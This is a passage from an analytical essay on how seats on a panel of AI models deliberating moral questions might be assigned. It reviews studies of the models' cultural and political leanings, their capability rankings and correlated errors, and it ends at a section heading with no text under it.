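Haslett and colleagues tested this assumption with ten models from American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and ten from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Each model answered two surveys. The first consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents had already answered. The second was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which 517 Chinese and 515 American participants had already taken. Its 36 statements cover care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

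The researchers gave each survey in English and in Chinese. They also either told the model that it was American, told it that it was Chinese, or didn't mention nationality. Each model took each version 20 times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

To compare a model with a person, they standardised each one's ratings so that a general tendency to give high or low scores would not affect the result. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets, which for standardised ratings is the same as the correlation. A value of 1 means the model and the person rank and space the items identically, and 0 means their ratings are unrelated.

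In the main comparison, the researchers assigned the models no nationality and matched the language to the respondents. They excluded Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and ERNIE 4.5 because each refused to answer some World Values Survey items, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 attempts. That left seven American models and eight Chinese ones.

On both surveys, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. For the World Values Survey, the size of the effect comes from a regression that predicts similarity from the respondent's nationality, the model's origin and the interaction between them. The researchers coded Chinese as +0.5 and American as −0.5. The coefficient for nationality was −0.30, so an average model was 0.30 less similar to a Chinese respondent than to an American one. The interaction was +0.03, and half of it applies in each direction:

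- For American models, the gap is 0.30 + 0.015 = 0.315.
- For Chinese models, the gap is 0.30 − 0.015 = 0.285.

Replacing an all-American panel with an all-Chinese one therefore closes about a tenth of the gap. A panel of five with two Chinese members would have an average gap of 0.303, hardly different from the all-American figure.

These numbers describe survey ratings, not verdicts, and even a small difference between models could tip the vote on a closely divided question. But a Chinese model would not necessarily tip it towards the Chinese public's view. On homosexuality, the Chinese models' ratings were on average slightly more permissive than the American models', although Chinese respondents were less permissive than Americans.

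The Moral Foundations Questionnaire gave no evidence that a model's origin affected the gap. Much of the gap came from the statements about care, which Americans and models of both origins rated highly but Chinese participants rated about average. This survey is a weaker test, though, because it separates the two publics poorly. The average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese participants' ratings. Even so, all 20 models leaned further towards the American participants than the Chinese average did.

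Excluding some models could have hidden part of the effect of origin. One of them, ERNIE, comes from Baidu, and Buyl and colleagues found that Baidu's model was more oriented towards the domestic market than Alibaba's. However, ERNIE did answer when the researchers assigned it a nationality, and in that larger comparison origin had an even smaller effect on answers to the World Values Survey.

A later study with other models supports the same conclusion. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked an American, a Polish and a Chinese model to answer World Values Survey questions as 63 kinds of people from the three countries, defined by sex, age and education. None of the models fitted its home country best. The worst fit between any model and country was between Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Chinese respondents. Qwen has about four billion parameters,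 while the other two models have 11 and 12 billion, so its size may partly explain its poor fit.

The surveys may exaggerate how Western the models are. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found the usual Western lean in models from the United States, Europe and China, and in one with joint Saudi and Chinese origins. But it attributes the result less to training data than to the method, which places a model on a map of world cultures by its answers to ten questions in English. This criticism applies less to Haslett and colleagues, who used 55 items and matched the language to the respondents. They still relied on questionnaires, though, and they suggest that other ways of eliciting moral values might give different results.

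### Where a developer's country does matter

Buyl and colleagues tested 19 models in late 2024 without using questionnaires. They had the models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of state to activists, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person. The researchers had labelled each person with political themes, such as human rights or nationalisation, so they could work out which causes each model favoured.

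Models from Western countries were relatively positive about people associated with peace, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the language and the developer differ in that comparison, so it can't show how much either contributes. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026) in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", though they could add up across many users.

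Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's model differed in whether they favoured the United States and Europe or China and Russia. A designer who reserves one seat for an American model and one for a Chinese model still has to decide which political views from each country the panel should represent.

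In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) traced such leanings to a stage of training. They took seven small models from different developers and compared each one after its initial training on text with the version its developer had trained further to answer users. They gave each model disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had crossed a border, and had it choose which country had acted more justifiably.

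Further training moved six of the seven models in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. With only seven models, that count could easily be luck, but one shift was very large: Qwen 2.5 went from roughly neutral towards China to favouring it by odds of about 18 to 1. The other three Chinese models ended close to neutral or slightly against China. So even on international politics, where a model's origin seems to matter most, the effect of giving a seat to a Chinese model would depend on which one was chosen.

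The evidence on moral values is more mixed. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, report the clearest match between models and their makers' countries. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They scored the answers on six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. On all six, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as the two countries' publics. For example, the American models generally agreed with banning unpaid internships and the Chinese models tended to disagree, which fits greater acceptance of hierarchy in China.

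Negru and colleagues made this comparison only on statements where the two groups of models had answered differently, which exaggerates how far apart the models are because it leaves out every agreement. This selection doesn't explain why the differences ran in the expected direction, so the study is still evidence that a model's origin has some effect on its answers. But two models from each country are too few to show that the effect is typical.

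*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) compared DeepSeek with ChatGPT and Gemini by having each model rate how much it resembled the people in 40 short portraits. DeepSeek gave lower ratings to people who seek power and achievement, as one might expect of a model from a more collectivist society, but it did not give higher ratings to people who value helping others, which a cultural explanation would also predict. The explanation DeepSeek generated for its low ratings was that, as an AI, it has no ambitions. The ratings may therefore reflect how its developer trained it to describe itself rather than a view about whether ambition is good. The estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

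Other work found that Chinese and Western models mostly agree. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier set of dilemmas between two worthy values. Models from both regions tended to choose truth over loyalty, the long term over the short term, and the community over the individual. The respective shares across the models in the earlier study were about 93%, 84% and 72%. The preference for community counts against the proposal, because anyone who wanted a Chinese model to represent collectivist values would have found the same preference in the Western models. These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they show only that the convergence is not new.

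### How both findings can hold

Haslett and colleagues asked how closely models resemble two national publics, whereas most of the studies that found an effect of origin compared models with one another. If the Chinese public stood at 0 on a scale and the American public at 100, with American models at 95 and Chinese models at 88, comparing the models would show a real difference by country, in the expected direction. But both groups of models would be far closer to the American public than to the Chinese public, so a seat for a Chinese model would represent the Chinese public very badly.

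Models can also differ by maker in ways that have nothing to do with nationality. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models from six companies judge 116 small wrongs that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. One was an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Models from the same company tended to give similar judgments, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty.

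Most of the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the American sample did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The models from Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek were closer to the American sample than the newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were. Kirgis's comparison has no Chinese sample, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's models were closer still to people in China. But it suggests that a company's models are a poor stand-in even for people in the company's own country.

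The panel's topic matters too. The studies by Buyl and colleagues and by Bladon and Bent covered leaders, activists and disputes between states, which governments care about. Haslett and colleagues note that Chinese regulations require the country's models to embed socialist values, but their own study mostly covered personal morality, where developers may have less reason to depart from the common pattern. A panel on territorial disputes might therefore need models from several countries more than a panel on euthanasia would.

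### Why the models lean the same way

Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the causes of the American lean, because developers disclose little about how they train their models. One likely cause is shared training data, since about half of the text on the web is in English and developers everywhere need as much text as they can get.

Another possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older model's output. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's GPT models. Distillation could pass an American lean from one model to the next, but it can't explain how the first model acquired that lean.

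The third candidate is similar fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for users. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Rewarding harmlessness could push a model towards high ratings on the statements about care, which account for much of the gap on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Rewarding harmlessness is a less obvious explanation for the answers about divorce or casual sex.

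*Computational Orientalism* (2026) suggests that a developer's country shapes a model only if the training data is insulated from Western writing. It cites one study in which GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot each reflected the dominant norms of their home countries, and another in which six Indian models were no closer to Indian values than Western models were. Insulation would explain the difference between these findings, but it fits Bladon and Bent's results less well. They say Qwen was trained mainly on Chinese-language text, yet it favoured China only after the further training.

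The cause affects whether developers could build better candidates for the seats. If English data is responsible, a developer would need a very large amount of text in other languages, which may not exist for smaller ones. If fine-tuning is responsible, the repair could take little work. Liu and colleagues report that a version of Meta's Llama with additional Chinese training had a strong affinity with Chinese survey answers. That model would be hard to place in a scheme that assigns seats by the developer's country, since an American company built the underlying model.

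Czolgowski and Iyasele tried a small repair of this kind by retraining the Polish model, Bielik, on fewer than 1,200 examples chosen to improve its answers for the five groups it fitted worst. This took less than 15 minutes on a single processor and reduced the misfit by 16.8%. But the problem partly moved from elderly Americans, who had been the worst-fitting groups, to elderly Chinese people, who became the worst-fitting groups afterwards. A developer who tunes a model to represent one public would need to check how this affects its answers for others.

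### Societies with no model of their own

The 19 models that Buyl and colleagues tested came from eight countries: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. None came from Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, or South or Southeast Asia. Developers elsewhere also make models, but the World Values Survey covers several times as many countries as these eight. A panel with a seat for every training culture would still leave out most societies, and its seats would go to societies with large technology companies.

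A locally made model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Computational Orientalism* cites a study of six Indian models in which the average American survey respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of the models. Giving one of them a seat would do little to represent India, though it would appear to.

Giving each country a seat can also hide disagreement within countries. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared several popular models with public opinion in India, East Asia and Southeast Asia. The models generally matched opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Liu and colleagues found that models were worst at matching people under 29, in both the United States and China. A Muslim in India or a student in Shanghai might gain little from a seat assigned to their country.

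### Changing the language or the persona

A designer could instead keep the same models and change their instructions. The panel could deliberate in Chinese, or each member could be told that it is a citizen of a particular country, such as China. This would also let the panel represent countries that have no model.

Haslett and colleagues measured how survey language and persona nationality affect a model's answers to the World Values Survey. The answers were 0.042 more similar to those of respondents whose language matched the survey's, and 0.038 more similar to those of respondents whose nationality matched the persona's. Switching from English to Chinese raises similarity to Chinese respondents and lowers similarity to Americans, so it changes the gap between them by twice 0.042, or 0.084.

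| Change | Reduction in the gap | Share of the average gap of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all American models with Chinese ones | 0.030 | 10% |
| Give the survey in Chinese instead of English | 0.084 | 28% |
| Assign a Chinese persona instead of an American one | 0.076 | 25% |

Either change to the instructions reduces the gap more than replacing every model on the panel. If the average gap lies midway between the extremes, making both changes would reduce it from about 0.38 to about 0.22. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from separate regressions that excluded different models. A designer who currently assigns no nationality would probably also gain less from adding a Chinese persona, since the table's figure is for switching from an American one.

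Haslett and colleagues describe these effects as slight, and the remaining gap is large. But the comparison with the first row counts against reserving seats by origin. On the World Values Survey, the Chinese persona helped American models slightly more than it helped Chinese ones, so a designer who wanted a Chinese voice would have no clear reason to start with a Chinese model.

The benefits also vary. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier work in which naming a country in the instructions brought later GPT models closer to the public in 71% to 81% of countries. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the gains depended on the model, the country and the wording. Shankar and colleagues found that local languages and demographic descriptions only partly corrected the models' errors about religion.

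Changing the language a model is prompted in can change its moral judgments without making them more representative of that language's speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models judged dilemmas differently in different languages, but that their decisions had only sparse and inconsistent links to the speakers' values. A panel that deliberated in Hindi might therefore reach a different verdict for reasons that have little to do with what Hindi speakers believe.

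A further problem with personas is that a model answering as a Chinese citizen is estimating what Chinese people think. If thousands of them have answered the same question in a survey, the results are better evidence than the model's estimate. Defenders can reply that no survey covers every dilemma and that a panel can extend known values to new cases. That is a good reason to want such a panel, but it assumes that a model that matches a public's views on familiar questions will also match them on unfamiliar ones, which the studies described here did not test.

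### Applying the four tests

An advantage of assigning seats by training culture is that the designer can do it before knowing how the models will vote, by looking up where each developer is based. The designer should still fix the population and the number of seats in advance, because either could decide the outcome if the models did vote by country.

The rule also keeps some trivial changes in the pool from shifting the balance of seats. If Alibaba releases a minor update to Qwen, the Chinese share of the seats stays the same, whereas a rule that seated every eligible model would give China another vote. The verdict could still change if the update replaced the old version on the panel, or if someone reclassified a model of mixed origin, such as the Llama with Chinese training.

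This view fails the test of definiteness. Haslett and colleagues began with 20 models, ten from each of two countries. If a panel of five must include at least two models from each country, 10,800 of the 15,504 possible panels, or about 70%, still qualify. Even if the rule also fixed which country got the third seat, 5,400 panels would remain. A designer could narrow the choice further by taking each country's most widely used models, but much of the selection would then be based on popularity.

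The reason behind the rule is relevant when the panel is meant to represent several societies, though whether that would make its verdict legitimate is a separate question. But a developer's country is weak evidence of whose views its models express, except perhaps on international politics. A better rule would seat the models whose answers come closest to those of the people concerned, wherever the models were developed, using whichever prompt language and persona produce the closest match. The designer would have to demonstrate the match with survey data for each group. Even the model that best matches Chinese respondents may answer more like Americans, as all 20 models did in Haslett and colleagues' comparison.

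## The view that seats should go to the most capable models

If a panel's verdict is meant to be evidence about the right answer, the obvious members are the models most likely to find that answer. A weaker model added for variety also adds its mistakes. This argument comes from work on factual questions, and its extension to moral panels is a reconstruction.

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes, adding voters makes the majority more reliable if they judge independently and are all equally likely to be right, with a better than even chance. This favours large panels over selective ones when the models are equally capable, but adding weaker models to a strong one can make the result worse. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and two others answer 70%, with independent errors. The majority is right when both weaker models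 are right (49% of the time), or when only one of them is right and the strong model agrees with it (another 37.8%). The total is 86.8%, which is lower than the strong model's 90%. The two weaker models would each need to be right more than 75% of the time for the panel to beat the strong model. Real models also tend to make the same mistakes, which usually reduces the benefit of a vote further.

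Taken to its limit, the argument implies that if one model is far enough ahead of the rest, the designer should ask only that model instead of using a panel.

### Evidence from questions with known answers

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 reached 84.3%, about 19 fewer correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 each also scored higher than the vote. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote gives no way to tell which one.

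The voters included models with accuracy as low as 57.7%, so this is a better argument for leaving out weak models than for abolishing panels. A vote among the four strongest might well have done better than a vote among all 15.

Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, studied the selection of members directly, using 23 models and three sets of hard science questions. They compared eight ways of choosing a group:

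- by size
- by family
- by another model's recommendation
- by accuracy
- by how much the models' correct answers differed
- by how much their wrong answers differed
- by accuracy combined with each of those two measures of difference

They then combined the answers in three ways. A program sent each question to a single model, the models voted, or a judge model picked the best answer.

Adding models nearly always lowered a group's result relative to its best member. Groups of the most accurate models had the greatest potential, because they were the most likely to include a correct answer, but they seldom beat their best member. Groups from a single family did best relative to their best member, though usually this meant only that they fell short of it by the least. Because each group is compared with its own best member, a weak group can score higher on this measure than a strong one while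 giving fewer correct answers.

Asking one model several times worked better. On the hardest set of questions, the best single-model result rose from 29.4% with one attempt to 32.2% with a vote among five attempts, and to 36.5% when a judge picked among them. Other studies have reported gains from mixed groups, so Marjanović and colleagues don't conclude that such groups are futile. None of their three systems let the models exchange arguments.

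They also found that a model's advertised speciality was a poor guide to its ability. Versions of Llama 3.1 with extra training in physics or chemistry did no better than the ordinary version, even in those subjects. A designer should probably not assume that a model marketed for ethical advice is better at giving it.

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for a "best single" answer, but its evidence is weaker. Five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions. In the "best single" condition, GPT-4o picked one of the five drafts. In the other three conditions, a model ranked the drafts without knowing which model wrote each, a model scored them against criteria, or GPT-4o judged a debate in which an advocate defended each draft. GPT-4o then graded the results. It preferred the "best single" answer 82.5% of the time, against 13.8% for the debate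 and less than 4% for each of the others.

The "best single" method needs all five drafts, so its answer is not the work of one model alone. GPT-4o also graded its own selections, so it would tend to grade in favor of the draft it had already picked. A second grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o in 68.4% of cases. At most, the study supports giving a panel a capable judge.

The closest moral parallel is the self-driving car study by Todorov and colleagues. Before the debate, the average gap between Qwen3's choices and the public's was 0.111, compared with 0.277 to 0.373 for the other four models and 0.315 for the panel's final verdicts. Qwen3 changed its vote in 34.4% of dilemmas, more often than any other model, and nearly always to join the majority. If public preference is the standard, the designer should have used Qwen3's initial choices instead of holding a debate.

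### Agreement with human judgments

The easiest substitute for an answer key is majority opinion. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and seven models judge 500 short moral cases, with three people judging each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. They agreed with one another slightly more often, in 91.2% of cases.

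The top three models are almost tied on these scores, with a difference of about three cases in 500 between first and third. The order also depends on the type of case. Claude matched people best on duties and Gemini on justice. Google's small Gemma 12B tied for first on virtues, but did no better than chance at judging which of two options produced more overall welfare. A dilemma about ventilators involves duties, justice and welfare, so it is unclear which of these scores should be used to assign the seats.

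Models can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. In one case, someone asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver says no, because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across the cases about duties, the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time, whereas the annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant". A model that responds to how bad the whole situation sounds may agree with people here but not in an unfamiliar case. A model's reasons also matter in a debate, because other members may adopt them.

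Machidon and colleagues treat the majority view as a point of comparison, not as moral truth. Their five annotators shared a broadly Central European background. A larger and more varied sample would represent more people, but its majority could still be wrong. Many societies once accepted slavery, and a model whose answers matched theirs would have scored well on such a test.

### Tests of moral reasoning

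Expert judgment might be a better standard than popular opinion. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, philosophers listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. A model then checks how many of those points an answer includes.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that many of these criteria are too narrow. Under the benchmark's own instructions, a criterion should fit most good answers and not depend on one line of argument. By that standard, 44% of the criteria needed rewording. GPT-5.4 proposed the new wording and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. With the reworded criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, and several models changed rank.

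| Model | Original score | Original place | Score after rewording | Place after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.06 | 1 | 91.84 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.04 | 2 | 91.04 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.00 | 3 | 90.22 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.42 | 4 | 89.54 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.23 | 5 | 90.17 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.59 | 6 | 88.85 | 10 |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 70.91 | 8 | 89.87 | 6 |
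| GPT-5.4 | 70.24 | 9 | 89.88 | 5 |

A designer who seated the five highest-scoring models would include Qwen 3.5 9B under the original criteria and GPT-5.4 under the reworded ones. GPT-5.4 would get the last seat by a hundredth of a point, and it may have benefited from helping to reword the criteria. Under the original criteria, Qwen 3.5 9B also scored higher than a version of Qwen 3.5 with more than 40 times as many parameters, so a high score on this test is not the same as general capability.

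The ranking of models also changes with the task. On 100 of the dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro's open-ended answers scored higher than those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar then asked the models to write their own lists of criteria and measured how much of the philosophers' lists these captured. Claude scored highest of the three at 89.0% and Gemini lowest at 83.6%, below even the small Llama 3.1 8B at 86.2%. Such results may show, as Zhu and Lazar conclude, that models reason about morality better than earlier work suggested, but they don't help a designer decide which models reason best.

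High scores may also overstate moral ability. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to the university news site UAB Reporter (2026), they warn that models have in effect memorised existing test questions and the commentary on them. Models have also given opposite answers to the same question in open-ended and multiple-choice form.

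Haas and colleagues propose testing models on unfamiliar cases while varying details that should matter and details that shouldn't. For example, deceiving a spouse can be acceptable when planning a surprise party, regardless of the day of the week. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter that he does not believe current systems have moral competence. Such tests would give a designer better grounds for choosing panel members, but Haas and colleagues also acknowledge that morality varies between cultures, so each culture may need its own tests.

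### Why a moral ranking takes sides

Whoever writes the test of capability has to decide which details should matter, and that decision can settle the question the panel is supposed to consider, because the panel's verdict will tend to repeat the test writer's view. In Zohny's ventilator case, the reallocation rule lets a committee take a ventilator from a patient who is getting worse. The test will favour models that oppose the rule if it gives credit for treating this as a wrong in itself, and models that support the rule if it gives credit only for comparing the numbers of survivors.

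A designer could instead use a standard that favours neither side, such as consistency. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Both sides of the ventilator debate can agree that this is a fault. But a model that always gave the ventilator to the richer patient would also be consistent. Consistency also gives no reason to prefer one model over another among those that pass a consistency test.

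In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that there can be no moral answer key because reasonable people disagree about morality. They propose judging whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent. Two models could reach opposite verdicts on a case about ventilators and both pass.

A standard strong enough to rank the models tends to favor some moral views over others, while a neutral one leaves many models tied. One response is to test models on moral cases where almost everyone agrees, then trust the best scorers with the hard cases, much as one might check a scale with known weights. But strong models will probably get similar scores on easy cases, and doing well on them may not mean doing well on hard ones.

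Factual knowledge is a more promising basis for a ranking, because factual answers can be checked. In Zohny's second debate, the case for the lottery rested partly on a claim about English law, and a model that gets the law wrong could mislead the whole panel. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal provisions models cited in written answers were correct. The rest were either the wrong provision or nonexistent. Ranking models by their legal and medical knowledge would be relevant to the ventilator case without favouring a moral position. But it would not show which of two well-informed models gives the facts their proper moral weight.

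The difficulty is also smaller for a panel meant to find arguments, because the designer can count the considerations a model raises without grading its verdict. On 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 741 points in GPT-5.4's lists that the philosophers' lists lacked, and 418 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. By this measure GPT-5.4 is the better choice, although Gemini scored higher on the benchmark. The count is rough because GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were new, and because about 45% of the new points across all models concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the dilemma, some of which may not be moral considerations.

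### A minimum standard instead of a ranking

A defender of the view can stop ranking models and require only a minimum standard. People who disagree about which model is the best moral reasoner may still agree that some are unfit. They could exclude a model that invents laws, overlooks a patient's refusal of treatment, or chooses between answers mostly by the position in which they appear, as Gemma did when Awuni and colleagues had it compare pairs of answers. Many current models might pass. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

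A minimum standard also fits the available data better. In the Colombian study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than every other model, but the next three were statistically indistinguishable from one another, as were the models within several lower groups. The results support sorting the models into tiers more than ranking them from first to fifteenth.

But a minimum standard doesn't determine which models get seats. Suppose 12 of 20 models pass and split seven to five on a dilemma. There are 792 possible panels of five, and 246 of them (31%) would return the minority view. A designer could still choose members to get a particular verdict, so another rule is needed for filling the seats.

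The designer must also decide where to set the minimum score. In Machidon and colleagues' data, requiring 80% agreement with the human majority would separate two related Slovenian models, which scored 80.0% and 79.9%. A minimum that fell in a wide gap between scores would be easier to defend, if there is such a gap.

### Whether moral questions have correct answers

Choosing the models most likely to be right makes sense only if moral questions have correct answers. Moral realists hold that they do, and that these answers do not depend on anyone's opinion. If so, some models may well be better than others at finding them, and Condorcet's reasoning could apply to a moral panel. There would then be a best panel, but the designer would have no agreed way to identify it.

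If moral correctness instead depends on a society's own standards, the most capable model is the one that best understands and applies those standards. Surveys of that society would then be direct evidence of a model's ability. If moral verdicts only express attitudes and are never correct or incorrect, no model is more likely than another to be right. A designer could still exclude models that get facts wrong or contradict themselves, but would have no reason based on moral correctness to rank the others.

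Some moral questions may have one correct answer, while others have several acceptable ones. For example, selling ventilators to the highest bidder may be plainly wrong, while the lottery and the reallocation rule may both be defensible. Capable models would probably agree that the sale is wrong, so it would hardly matter which of them were on the panel for that question. They might disagree about the other two rules, but if both are acceptable, a model's greater capability would be no reason to prefer its answer.

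A realist can object that the second question may simply be harder. In mathematics, the strongest solver is sometimes right when everyone else is wrong. But a mathematician can usually show others a proof, which lets them confirm both the answer and the solver's ability. Moral arguments rarely settle disputes this way.

### Choosing the test before the models

The rule "seat the most capable models" is too vague to determine a panel. A rule such as "seat the five highest scorers on this test" is definite, except when scores tie, and a designer can apply it before knowing the verdict. The designer also has to commit to the test before then, because the original and reworded versions of *MoReBench* select different panels, and someone who knew how the models would vote could choose the version that gave the result they wanted.

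Whether a model's capability is a relevant reason to give it a seat depends on the test used to measure it. Accuracy on legal questions is a good reason to seat a model on a panel that must interpret the law, but a high score for moral reasoning is a good reason only for people who accept the moral assumptions behind the score.

The rule's main weakness is instability. When a hundredth of a point separates fifth place from sixth, a minor update or a few reworded criteria can change the panel and possibly its verdict. Replacing the panel with the single best model makes this worse, because the verdict then depends on which model ranks first. In a pool that splits 11 to 9, 45% of the models would return the minority view if asked alone, compared with 40% of five-member panels. The rule would be most secure if one model had a clear lead on a measure that everyone accepted, as Gemini 3.1 Pro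 nearly did in Colombian law. Neither Machidon and colleagues nor Zhu and Lazar found such a leader in moral judgment.

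## The view that seats should go to the models that disagree most

If three models on a panel of five always give the same verdict, they can outvote the other two on every question, yet they contribute no more information than one of them would alone. A designer who wants five useful opinions should therefore measure how much the eligible models differ and seat the most varied set. Computer scientists have developed this idea for questions with known answers, and the version for moral panels given here is a reconstruction. A defender could hope that a varied panel will be less likely to repeat one shared mistake and will raise considerations that similar models would all miss.

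### Why company names are a poor guide

The simplest way to seek variety is to take models from different companies. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed such panels for grading other models' answers. Their panels of smaller models from different families outperformed single large judges on six datasets. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, points out that the panels were compared with an average judge, not the best one available.

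Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, a tendency researchers call correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

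Sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by about two percentage points in the first collection and about seven in the second. Accuracy mattered more. In the first collection, the researchers' regression predicts a rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A designer who seats the most capable models therefore tends to seat models that make the same mistakes, even if each comes from a different company.

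Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* when they changed only one member's model family. Two models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and a third audited each quotation. Using an auditor from another family did not make the verdicts correct more often, or more independent of the verdicts a single model gave on the same evidence.

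### Counting effective votes

A designer can directly measure how much models' errors overlap. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong when it differed from their most common label. The correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all 36 pairs of models, was 0.391. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that the two always err on the same items.

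A formula from survey statistics converts this average into an effective number of votes, meaning how many independent voters would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. Nine judges count as nine votes if the correlation is 0 and as one vote if it is 1. At 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Kohli also had the nine models choose the better of two answers to a request, and the correlation was 0.44, which gives 1.99 votes.

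All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same individual error rates. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings of ambiguous sentences, but that would not explain why the models so often shared them.

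Adding similar judges hardly helps, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. With a correlation of 0.391, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6 votes. Choosing by family did not help either. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93. The three strongest correlations were all between models from different companies, and the highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

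The problem persists with newer models. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on similar language questions and found that the panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also had a different set of 32 models judge whether 1,000 online comments were toxic, which is closer to a moral judgment. Measured against the human majority, that panel had 1.68 effective votes.

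However, the count depends on what the designer compares. Li and colleagues also measured how each model's answers differed from the whole distribution of human answers, instead of marking them right or wrong. By one measure of how varied those differences were, the 32 models on the language questions were worth between 4.2 and 6.5 independent human judges, so a designer could truthfully describe the same panel as worth two votes or six.

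### Scoring a panel's variety

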